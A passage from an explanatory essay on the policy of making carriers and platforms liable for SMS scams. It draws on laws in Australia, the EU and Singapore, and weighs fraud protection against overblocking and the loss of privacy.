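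Other governments have been extending responsibility beyond banks. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that lets the government impose anti-scam duties on banks, carriers and digital platforms, with fines of more than A$50 million. In November 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed that online platforms should repay banks for refunds to fraud victims if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. That gives platforms a reason to act on reports of fraud, but little reason to look for it themselves.

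The main objection is that liability gives carriers more reason to overblock. A carrier that has to pay for a missed scam but loses nothing when it blocks a genuine reminder will block more reminders. New and small senders would suffer first because they have no long track record. A carrier might also demand deposits, insurance or access to the clinic's transcripts. A hospital chain could afford the deposits and insurance more easily than a clinic with two dentists, and the carrier would gain more patient data and more power over who can send texts.

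Singapore limits this problem by tying payment to duties that a carrier can perform. A carrier that has checked its aggregators and filtered known links owes nothing for a scam that gets through. This gives customers weaker protection against new methods, including conversations that contain no link. A duty to stop all fraud would cover these methods, but the carrier would have to read far more of its customers' messages.

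Liability for fraud wouldn't help a patient whose clinic gave her honest but wrong advice about fasting. To prevent such mistakes, a carrier would have to check the medical accuracy of every text. The clinic knows which test she is having and can make its agent pass questions about fasting to a nurse, so it makes more sense to hold the clinic responsible.
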